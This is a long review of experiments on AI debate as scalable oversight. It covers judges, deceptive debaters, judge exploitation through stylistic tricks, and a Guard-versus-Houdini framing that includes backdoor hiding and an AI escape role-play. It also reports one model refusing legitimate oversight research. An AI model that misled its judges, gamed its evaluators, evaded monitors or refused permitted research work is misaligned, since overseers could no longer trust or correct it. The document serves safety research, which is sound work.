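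A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added the missing replies. Professional writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had five minutes for each judgement, again with the story on the screen. They could also abstain. The payments at first made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure, and later for those who were less than 75% sure. After the counter-arguments, the results were:

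| Percentage of judgements | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, text and quotations | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| 60% threshold, arguments added | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 75% threshold, text and quotations | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 75% threshold, arguments added | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either payment scheme. Poor writing does not seem to explain this, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they targeted. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as of a story's mood, and both answers were partly defensible. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate might not suit reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

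Both studies were a demanding test of arguments. Judges in the comparison group had the story and the quotations each side had picked, so the arguments could help only by adding something to that evidence.

### Skilled debaters and a judge who cannot see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judges read the story at all. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The experiment included 413 debates and consultancies. In some, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, acted as the debaters or the consultant, and a person judged.

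With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single human consultant. If debate had no advantage, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. They did not run a group of unaided judges, who would have done little better than guessing.

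Debates were also quicker, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges received a small penalty for each extra round, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by tossing a coin at the start, but the average judge in a human debate did better than a coin toss.

The judges' errors help explain why an opponent was useful. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The most common fault in the debates that judges got wrong was that the honest debater had overlooked a useful argument or passage, which happened in 46% of them. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after one round or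 immediately after changing their mind.

Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 was the expert. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 argued badly. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it poor at answering its opponent. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can tell from a clumsy lie which side the consultant is on, whereas an honest consultant never gives such a clear sign.

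The researchers concluded that debate works better as the experts become more skilled, while consultancy works worse. The evidence for this trend is thin, since it comes from comparing people with one model whose instructions they had not optimised heavily. They also started the four kinds of session at different times, beginning data collection in February 2023 and adding consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July.

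Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why debate had helped their judges but not those in the earlier experiments. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story.

### Training a debater and a judge together

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2 as both the debaters and the judge. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models did not engage with their opponents and could not argue coherently over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other's, and answer the objections it expected.

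The judge depends on quotations, as one test question shows. The question was whether a character called Dan had taken another, Blote, to a time-machine factory or a prison. The debater for the factory quoted genuine passages in which Dan finds a firm named Time, Incorporated, and Blote admires what he takes to be the assembly area. The right answer was the prison, and the other debater quoted Dan's remark that this was where people "do time". But that quotation contained a harmless copying error, so it failed the software's matching test just as an invented one would have, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

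Radhakrishnan trained the debater by reinforcement learning. The same model wrote both arguments, and the reward for each depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer to the other one. Meanwhile, the judge learned from an answer key to predict the right answer based on the two arguments. A second, "blind" judge had the same training but never saw the arguments. Training used 1,586 questions, and another 500 were held back for testing.

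| Training step | Judge with arguments (% right) | Blind judge (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 |

The benefit of seeing the arguments grew from about 6 points to about 11. Since the blind judge did not improve on the test questions, the other judge had probably learned to make better use of the arguments, not just to recognise what right answers look like. The blind judge's 67% is still well above chance, possibly because some of the questions were about magazine articles, where general knowledge can help.

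The debater also improved, by about 100 Elo points according to Bowman's slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. But when Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strength using the same judge, the stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% therefore seems to have come mostly from training the judge.

Radhakrishnan thought the result was probably due to the limited capability of current models, and doubted that it should count heavily against debate. Training may instead have made true and false arguments more convincing by about the same amount, which would fit the data equally well. Bowman viewed the result more favourably, noting that the system as a whole got better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. That improvement relied on an answer key, which would not exist for questions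 that no human can answer. The longer-term plan was to train a judge on tasks with known answers and then use it on new ones, but this experiment did not test the second step.

Radhakrishnan also saw judge exploitation. In early runs, when only the debater was being trained, it learned stylistic tricks that the judge liked. When defending a wrong answer, for example, it would begin by conceding that the right one might seem correct at first glance. The problem disappeared once the judge was trained alongside the debater.

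### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, which had not read the story, chose the one it rated most convincing. The researchers tested the resulting debates on an AI judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, and on 21 people selected for agreeing with other judges and explaining their verdicts well. They did not tell these people during the test whether their verdicts were right.

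| Percentage of verdicts that were right | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| With the full story | at least 89 (estimate) | 92.5 |

Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the AI judge's accuracy with no help and its accuracy with the story. With debate, human judges came close to the accuracy of people who had read the story, although the score for humans without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

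The AI judge's consultancy score is low partly because the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which pulls the score towards 50% (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

With GPT-4-Turbo, debate had the advantage over consultancy that Michael and colleagues had not found with GPT-4. The better model is only part of the explanation, because debate also did better than consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first round of tests with people, when they used the older GPT-4 and did not select among its arguments. Differences in the instructions and in how the sessions ran probably mattered too.

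To see how debate changes as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models and rated them in a tournament. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Higher-rated debaters were more persuasive on both sides of a question, but the gain was larger when they defended the right answer. The pattern also held for two other AI judges. With consultants, however, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

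This differs from Radhakrishnan's result, perhaps because the debaters in the tournament varied more. The weaker ones misquoted the story more often and sometimes invented quotations, so part of the rise in accuracy may come from better quoting. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4. Human judges were also less accurate with weaker debaters, but their results with the two weak models were very similar, even though AI judges had rated one much more highly. People and AI models may therefore find different arguments persuasive.

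Khan and colleagues also tested whether a longer or more interactive debate helped. People who read a finished transcript were as accurate as people who could question the debaters after each round. AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Radhakrishnan's judge had also benefited from single arguments without asking any questions. These results weaken two of the three reasons Michael and colleagues had given for their success. The remaining reason, that the judge could not read the story, now looks the most important.

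More capable AI models judged the same transcripts more accurately, and debate closed a larger share of their gap. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, became much less accurate after the second round, which Khan and colleagues attribute to its inability to weigh a growing number of arguments. Training GPT-3.5 to give only the right answer made it a better judge, but training it to imitate the reasoning of human judges made it worse. The differences between models are early support for the deliberation hypothesis, since all the judges read the same debates without access to the story. But the weaker judges were also further behind the debaters in general ability, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a judge's own ability from the effect of the ability gap between judge and debaters.

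### Self-play and a stronger form of consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. The debaters were versions of Meta's open model Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. This training made it less likely to agree with a lone consultant and brought its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

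Each debater made two speeches. During training, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The score for a version was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debates that followed from it, and the debaters never saw an answer key. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. The standard method uses only which output is better, but their variant also uses the size of the difference, so a speech that moves the judge from 50% to 90% counts for more than one that moves it to 55%.

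After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions not used in training. The judge did not change during training, so the gain must have come from the arguments. Earlier work had not shown such a gain. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not make it more accurate.

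After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. The trained consultants appeared to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. A different judge, GPT-4o, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had, with a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned partly how to persuade the original judge, whereas the debaters learned something more general.

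Arnesen and colleagues then tested two new versions of consultancy to find out which feature of debate helps the judge. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate consultant for each answer, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

| Method | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy (%) |
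|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each case separately | 72 |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75 |
| Debate | Both cases, with a chance to reply | 77 |

Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points, and double consultancy beats it by 7. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading a case for each answer, preferably side by side. The chance to reply can explain at most the other two points, which may instead come from the difference in training. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, helped the judge just as much as debates with two.

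This is awkward for the theory, which relies on debaters exposing each other's errors. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether their debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge failed to use good refutations. Debaters this small may have been weak at refutation. The study also did not report the score of an unaided judge, so it compares debate only with versions of consultancy.

### Quotations, arguments and reasoning

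A debater benefits from finding the right passage in QuALITY. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for models that read long documents, adapted some of the questions and found that paragraphs extracted from the story were enough to solve most of them. Finding those paragraphs takes work, but a judge who sees them may need little further help.

Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because the arguments helped the debater on the wrong side more than the one on the right side. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide. Parrish and colleagues had also found in 2022 that quotations helped their judges, while arguments added nothing.

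Debaters who can only quote the text still compete, because each looks for passages that the other would prefer to leave out. In these experiments, that competition gave the judge enough evidence to settle most questions, although the judge saw only a small part of the text. This could be useful when the relevant material is too long for a supervisor to read, but it requires a source that both sides can quote and software can check. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, and note that a model may know things that it cannot easily cite.

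The experiments cannot show that arguments make up for a judge's weaker reasoning, because in the main comparisons the judge was not a weaker reasoner than the debaters. Michael and colleagues' participants took turns as judge and debater. Radhakrishnan used Claude 2 in every role, and Khan and colleagues' main AI judge was the same model as their debaters. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was a much more capable model than their debaters. All these judges lacked the text but could understand the relevant passage once someone showed it to them.

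A judge who can see the whole problem and still can't solve it needs a different kind of help from one who hasn't read the text. When Khan and colleagues tried questions without a hidden text, debate did not improve the judge's accuracy. Bowman hoped to move on to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people trained in other sciences struggle to answer even with a search engine. GPT-4 with web search got only 39% right, so it was a poor candidate for the expert's role. Bowman wrote that full tests with AI debaters on GPQA would have to wait for better models.

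## Experiments in which the judge sees everything but reasons less well

When the judge can see the whole problem, the debaters can help only by reasoning better than the judge and getting the judge to follow their reasoning. Researchers ran the first large tests of this kind in 2024, on models that newer ones have since replaced. Most of the AI judges did about as well without the debates as with them.

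Khan and colleagues ran into this difficulty before they chose QuALITY. They had copies of GPT-4 debate ten sets of ordinary test questions, with another copy as judge. On nine of the ten, the judge scored lower than GPT-4's best result when answering alone. They also had a weaker model, Anthropic's Claude 2, judge GPT-4 debates on MMLU questions, and it did no better than without debate. They suspected that Claude 2 could not deliberate well enough to use what it read, which is an early version of the deliberation hypothesis.

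### Nine sets of questions and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran a much larger test. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets, gave every question two possible answers, and grouped the sets by the kind of gap between debaters and judge.

| Type of gap | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Hidden text: only the debaters see the source | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation of the right answer |
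| Closed questions: judge and debaters see the same text | MMLU; TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions); GSM8K (school mathematics problems); PrOntoQA (logic puzzles); GPQA without the explanation |
| Images: judge and debaters see the same picture and text | MMMU (college-level questions about images) |

A PrOntoQA puzzle gives premises such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether another statement about Fae follows. One answer option is a valid chain of reasoning, and the other is the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped. For GSM8K, a model wrote 32 short programs to solve each problem, and the researchers kept one that gave the right result and one that did not. In most of the multiple-choice sets, they paired the right answer with a random wrong one, so the wrong option was sometimes easy to dismiss.

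The main debater was Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (about equally good), and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was the only judge for MMMU. Debates had three rounds, with speeches of up to 150 words. For each speech, the debater wrote four versions and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judge then read the transcript and answered without writing out any reasoning.

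### What the debates added

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but its advantage over the unaided judge depended on the type of gap and on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with no debate, hidden text | Debate compared with no debate, closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
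| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. The value of 0.037 for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence because the researchers made the same comparison for four judges, and one could easily have fallen below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. On the image questions, debate made no clear difference either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from any of the methods. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so on closed questions the debaters were no more capable than the judge. That explains why debate didn't help it, but not why its accuracy fell. Debate must have led it to answer some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

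On tasks with hidden text, every judge did better reading the source than reading a debate about it. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, note that in theory debate should come close to full access or even beat it. Gemma 7B could answer questions from an article but gained nothing from a debate that quoted the same article, although stronger judges did gain from debates by the same debater model. Gemma 7B could evidently read well enough, so it probably struggled to decide between two opposing accounts.

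The researchers then changed one feature of the set-up at a time, with little effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge was as accurate after one round as after three. It did not become noticeably more accurate when the best of four speeches was chosen, when it was given worked examples, or when the second debater could see the first one's speech before replying. When the judge had to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy stayed the same or fell. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that reasons for itself ignores the debaters' better reasoning.

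Kenton and colleagues call their result on the number of rounds a mildly negative sign for debate, but they expect models trained to win debates might use the later rounds better.

### Letting a debater choose its side

Half of the consultants in the main experiment were assigned a wrong answer to defend. A developer would more often face a model that argues for the answer it would itself give, so Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy and open debate, using the sessions they had already run. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then selected the consultancies in which the consultant had defended the answer Gemini gave. In the debates, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one that had chosen its side.

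In open consultancy, the consultant was about as likely to convince the judge when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, the judge sided with the chosen answer less often, which made it slightly less accurate when the choice was right and much more accurate when the choice was wrong. On closed questions and images, overall accuracy was about the same in both settings. With hidden text, it was higher in open consultancy.

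Even where overall accuracy was about the same, judges approved fewer wrong answers after an open debate, and those errors do the most harm if the verdicts serve as rewards in training. Open debate therefore gave weak judges some protection against a stronger model's mistakes, even where assigned-side debate did not make them more accurate than an unaided judge. The opponent still had to argue against the chosen answer even when it was right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose freely, as in the proposer-critic debates that other researchers later ran.

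### Stronger debaters made little difference

For debate to work on models far beyond human ability, judges should become more accurate as debaters improve. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: the four models, plus a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four speeches. Each debater wrote a single opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged a sample of 512 pairings. When the text was hidden, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate, as in Khan and colleagues' study. On closed questions, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little.

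One reason may be that a judge who can work out the answer depends less on what the debaters write. In every group of questions, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, especially on closed questions. But this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, whereas it did in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Radhakrishnan had found no clear rise in accuracy even when the text was hidden from the judge.

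Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) repeated the test on mathematics alone. They generated 100 wrong answers to GSM8K problems, each with a false proof, and paired them with the right answers. Seven models served as debaters, with one speech per side. The four judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

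The judges' rankings of the debaters suggest why. In the table below, 1 is the most persuasive debater and 7 the least.

| Debater | Llama 2 7B judge | Llama 3 8B judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
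| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-4o was one of the two most capable models in the group, but no judge ranked it higher than fifth. Even GPT-4o as judge ranked the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo above itself. Persuasiveness here had little to do with mathematical ability, so there was little reason to expect the more persuasive arguments to be more accurate.

Panickssery and colleagues also saw signs that judges favour models like themselves. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge ranked its own copy first, and the Llama 2 7B judge ranked a larger Llama 2 model first. Kenton and colleagues had similarly noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Debaters could exploit this bias, and it is another reason why an Elo rating may be a poor measure of the quality of a debater's arguments.

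The mathematics study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If a judge gets about 70 of 100 questions right, chance alone can move the score by nine points in either direction. A gain of six points, the size of the gain in the most encouraging study of the period, would therefore have been hard to detect.

### Judges trained on debates

In 2024, Charlie George reported in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* that weak judges could learn from stronger debaters on closed questions. George changed the choice of questions and the preparation of the judge.

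The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers. One debater defended that answer and the other defended the right one. Kenton and colleagues instead chose the wrong answer to each MMLU question at random.

The judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Each trained on 500 finished debates and their correct answers. As in Radhakrishnan's experiment, a "blind" judge trained on the same questions and answers but never saw a debate. This controls for anything a judge might learn about the subject or the format without the debates. George then tested all the judges on 1,000 other questions, running each debate twice with the order of the debaters swapped.

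| Percentage of answers correct | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge, no debate | 69.2 | 73.0 |
| Debate between GPT-4o debaters | 73.2 | 79.3 |
| Same, with the best of four speeches | 75.2 | 79.8 |

With the best speeches, GPT-3.5 gained 6 points as a judge and GPT-4o mini gained nearly 7, both more than chance could plausibly explain. A slightly later version of GPT-4o scored 79.8% as a blind judge. If that is the ceiling, debate closed about 57% of the gap for GPT-3.5 and almost all of it for GPT-4o mini. But that ceiling may be too low, because the debaters could reason privately before they wrote, whereas the blind judges were trained only to output an answer.

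Training the judge was essential. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge, reading the same kinds of debates, never beat the trained blind judge, whichever model was debating. George also found, as earlier researchers had, that debate did not help untrained judges on closed questions. The experiment does not show how much the choice of questions contributed, because George did not train a judge on easier questions.

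Training the judge did not guarantee a gain from debate either. When GPT-3.5 debated copies of itself, a trained GPT-3.5 judge scored 69.8%, about the same as without a debate. GPT-4o mini gained almost 5 points from debates between its own copies, while GPT-4o's gain of 3 points could have been chance. Judges also gained nothing when the training debates came from a mixture of weak and strong debaters. George supposes that these judges learned to ignore the debates, which would be sensible if many of the arguments were bad.

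For GPT-3.5, a larger gap in ability went with a larger benefit. If the gap itself were the obstacle, we would expect the opposite.

A commenter suggested that the judge, which was trained on GPT-4o's debates, may do worse with weaker debaters simply because their transcripts look less familiar. George replied that the debaters' ratings stayed about the same when an untrained judge rated them. This makes it more likely that the ratings reflect real differences in persuasiveness, but unfamiliar transcripts could still have affected the trained judge's accuracy.

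The study also did not compare debate with consultancy. A weak judge might gain just as much from reading one GPT-4o solution, since GPT-4o is usually right. The 6-point gain shows that the judge was able to use help from a stronger model, but not how much of the gain came from having two debaters argue.

### A test that could count against debate

Researchers had begun arguing about what such results would mean as soon as Khan and colleagues published their paper in early 2024. Under the post announcing it, a commenter who liked the work called the abstract's claim that debate consistently helps weaker judges overstated, because the paper had shown this only for QuALITY, and only for debaters who knew more than judges of otherwise similar ability. The commenter wanted a test on questions in a field like physics, with a clearly weaker model as judge and that model's own answers as the baseline.

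The commenter doubted that this test was possible yet, because only the best models seemed able to judge a debate sensibly. GPT-3.5 would be too weak to judge, and GPT-4 would be too close to the debaters in ability for any benefit to show.

Valentine, one of the paper's authors, agreed to qualify the abstract and largely accepted the diagnosis. In his experience, a judge had to be about as capable as GPT-4. He said the team had spent only a few weeks on questions without a hidden text and had trained no models for them, so he did not consider its failures there strong evidence. He also reported an unpublished check in which GPT-4 judged the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 was more accurate with debates than with consultancies, but he expected that people who knew the judge was an AI would find strange tactics that worked on it.

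Valentine then proposed an experiment to run once GPT-5 existed. GPT-5 would debate in front of a GPT-4 judge that could see all the text, on tasks where GPT-5 alone does much better than GPT-4 alone. If the judge did no better than it did unaided, Valentine would think less of debate. In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with GPT-4o among the judges of debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

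### Why the judges gained so little

The simplest explanation is that the judges had little room to improve. In Khan and colleagues' early attempts, GPT-4 already got more than 70% of the questions right in every set except GPQA. Valentine thinks that on such questions a transcript mostly adds noise. On harder questions, the debaters may not know enough. When the team tried GPQA, the debaters could not build a persuasive case for the right answer. Debate can help only on questions that the debaters can solve and the judge cannot, and in 2024 few question sets contained many of those. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), extra speeches were more useful when the judge was weaker, which fits this explanation.

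Lack of room for improvement cannot be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues' weaker judges scored well below 100% on the closed questions, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was a considerably better model. In George's experiment, an untrained GPT-3.5 judge also had plenty of room to improve but did not.

Many researchers blamed having debaters defend false answers. Developers had trained these models to be honest and helpful, and Khan and colleagues found that on subjects such as mathematics, debaters assigned the wrong answer would often concede. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, Rein (2024) describes abandoning an experiment for this reason. Five people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a short piece of code would produce, after hearing either a debate or a single consultant.

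One piece of code counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so it returned 0 for "Hello world". A GPT-4 Turbo consultant who had to defend the answer 1 argued that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense, and the judge rejected this argument. In the first pilot, the judges were right in all 10 consultancies and in 8 of 10 debates. For a second pilot, Rein switched to harder code and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On the harder code, the debaters with the right answer also made many mistakes. Rein did not count any of this against debate, because a test of oversight needs a model that can mislead the judge.

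But poor lying cannot explain why debate failed to beat the unaided judge, because a debater who concedes or talks nonsense when defending the wrong answer should make the judge more accurate. Forced defence does harm when the model argues well for a wrong answer it does not believe, which can mislead a judge who would have been right unaided. This may have happened to Gemini Pro 1.5. Elasky and colleagues point out that forced defence also weakens consultancy as a baseline.

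Another possibility is that the debaters were too weak to explain what they knew. This is plausible for GPT-3.5, whose debates did not help a trained judge of the same strength, but there is direct evidence against it for Gemini Pro 1.5. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the Gemini Pro 1.5 judge had decided wrongly, 12 on logic questions from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, and only one failure was due to poor arguing by the honest debater. The honest debater had often identified the exact flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not use it.

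The TruthfulQA debates failed for more varied reasons. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. Two failures were due to poor debating, two to an inattentive judge and one to a logical error. Settling the last dispute required outside information. A better judge would have avoided only some of these errors.

The logic debates are strong evidence that judges can fail to use a good argument, but the evidence comes from a small sample of one judge's errors on artificial puzzles. Shah and colleagues also had the impression, from the experiments as a whole, that the debaters' arguments were quite good and the models were "not very good at judging debates".

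The remaining dispute is whether the judges were unable to weigh arguments or merely lacked practice. Kenton and colleagues leaned towards lack of practice, because developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, and deciding between two opposing speeches is an unfamiliar task. They proposed training judges on debates, and George's results support them. A GPT-3.5 judge that had gained nothing from debates gained 4 to 6 points after training on just 500 examples. Such a small training set is unlikely to have given the model a new ability to reason. It may have taught GPT-3.5 to use an ability it already had, or only to recognise features that tend to go with the right side in GPT-4o's debates. Debaters that learned to imitate those features could easily exploit a judge that relied on them.

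Like Radhakrishnan, George trained the judges with an answer key and tested them only on new questions from the same set, so it is unknown whether the training would carry over to questions nobody can check.

The failures of 2024 therefore had several causes, but the most direct evidence points to the judges. It is harder to tell whether the size of the capability gap between debaters and judge also mattered, because Kenton and colleagues used the same debaters for every judge in their main comparison. The weaker judges therefore also faced the larger gap, as they had in Khan and colleagues' study. More recently, Elasky and colleagues distinguished judges that verify a critic's claims from judges that merely summarise them, though they do not try to explain all the earlier failures this way.

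## Experiments that vary the size of the capability gap

Debate may have helped weak judges so little because the capability gap between debaters and judges was too large, or because the judges were bad at weighing arguments from any debater. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, calls two similar explanations the gap account and the judge account. If the gap is the main problem, developers could keep it small by having each model supervise one that is only slightly more capable. They would do better to improve the judge if its own skill is the main problem, and it might then cope with much stronger debaters.

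### Why a weaker judge does not test the gap

In most experiments, including Kenton and colleagues' main comparison, a weaker judge is also further behind the debaters, so both accounts predict that it will do worse. Carro and colleagues, for example, use the same debater throughout, so the gap changes only when the judge does. They measure each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate, which describes the gap better than a general ranking of models but cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

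Separating them requires at least two judges and two sets of debaters. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of problems a model solves alone.

| | Debaters who solve 70% | Debaters who solve 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who solves 50% | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 40 points |
| Judge who solves 70% | No gap | Gap of 20 points |

If only the size of the gap mattered, debate would work equally well in the two combinations with a 20-point gap. If only the judge's ability mattered, the stronger judge would do better in those two combinations, and changing the debaters would make no difference to either judge. Both could also matter.

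It also matters whether "working well" means a large gain in accuracy or a high final accuracy. A weak judge has more room to gain but may be less able to use what it hears. When Elasky and colleagues upgraded the judge, narrowing its gap to the critic, debate's gain shrank. Debate therefore needs some gap to help, and the dispute is about whether the gap can become too wide.

### Oversight as a contest

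In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between a supervisor, the "Guard", and a model that tries to get past it, the "Houdini". In debate, the debaters are the Houdini and the judge is the Guard, who wins by picking the right answer.

The researchers played every Guard against every Houdini and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between its rating and the Houdini's, by the same formula Khan and colleagues used. But here a debater's rating reflects how often its debates end with the wrong verdict, not how often it beats other debaters.

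For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. They then fitted a curve with up to three stretches:

- below some level of general ability, skill at the game stays at a floor
- above that level, skill rises in a straight line
- above a second level, skill stays at a ceiling

A toddler, for instance, loses every game of chess, while two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues tested the curve with a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed all three stretches of the curve, with the ceiling starting where models found the perfect strategy.

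Besides debate, they tested the party game Mafia, a game of hiding and detecting backdoors in code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer.

In debates on TruthfulQA, the source of the main results, judges' ratings rose with general ability, but debaters' ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ both ratings were mostly flat. At face value, this supports the judge account, because a given judge made about as many mistakes with strong debaters as with weak ones. Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' ratings to stay flat, since extra skill helps both sides of a debate.

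However, the researchers used only 20 questions from each set. A more capable judge also knows more of the answers to TruthfulQA without any debate, so the rising line does not show that better judges made better use of the arguments.

### Supervision in steps

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' chances of success.

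Suppose that a supervisor has a 50% chance of winning against a target model 400 points above it in general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the supervisor instead starts with a model only 200 points above it, it faces a weaker opponent and wins about 76% of the time. After a win, the intermediate model can supervise the target, again with a 76% chance of winning. Both steps succeed about 58% of the time, which is better than the 50% chance of supervising the target directly. Three steps would succeed about 56% of the time and four about 52%, because each step adds another chance to fail.

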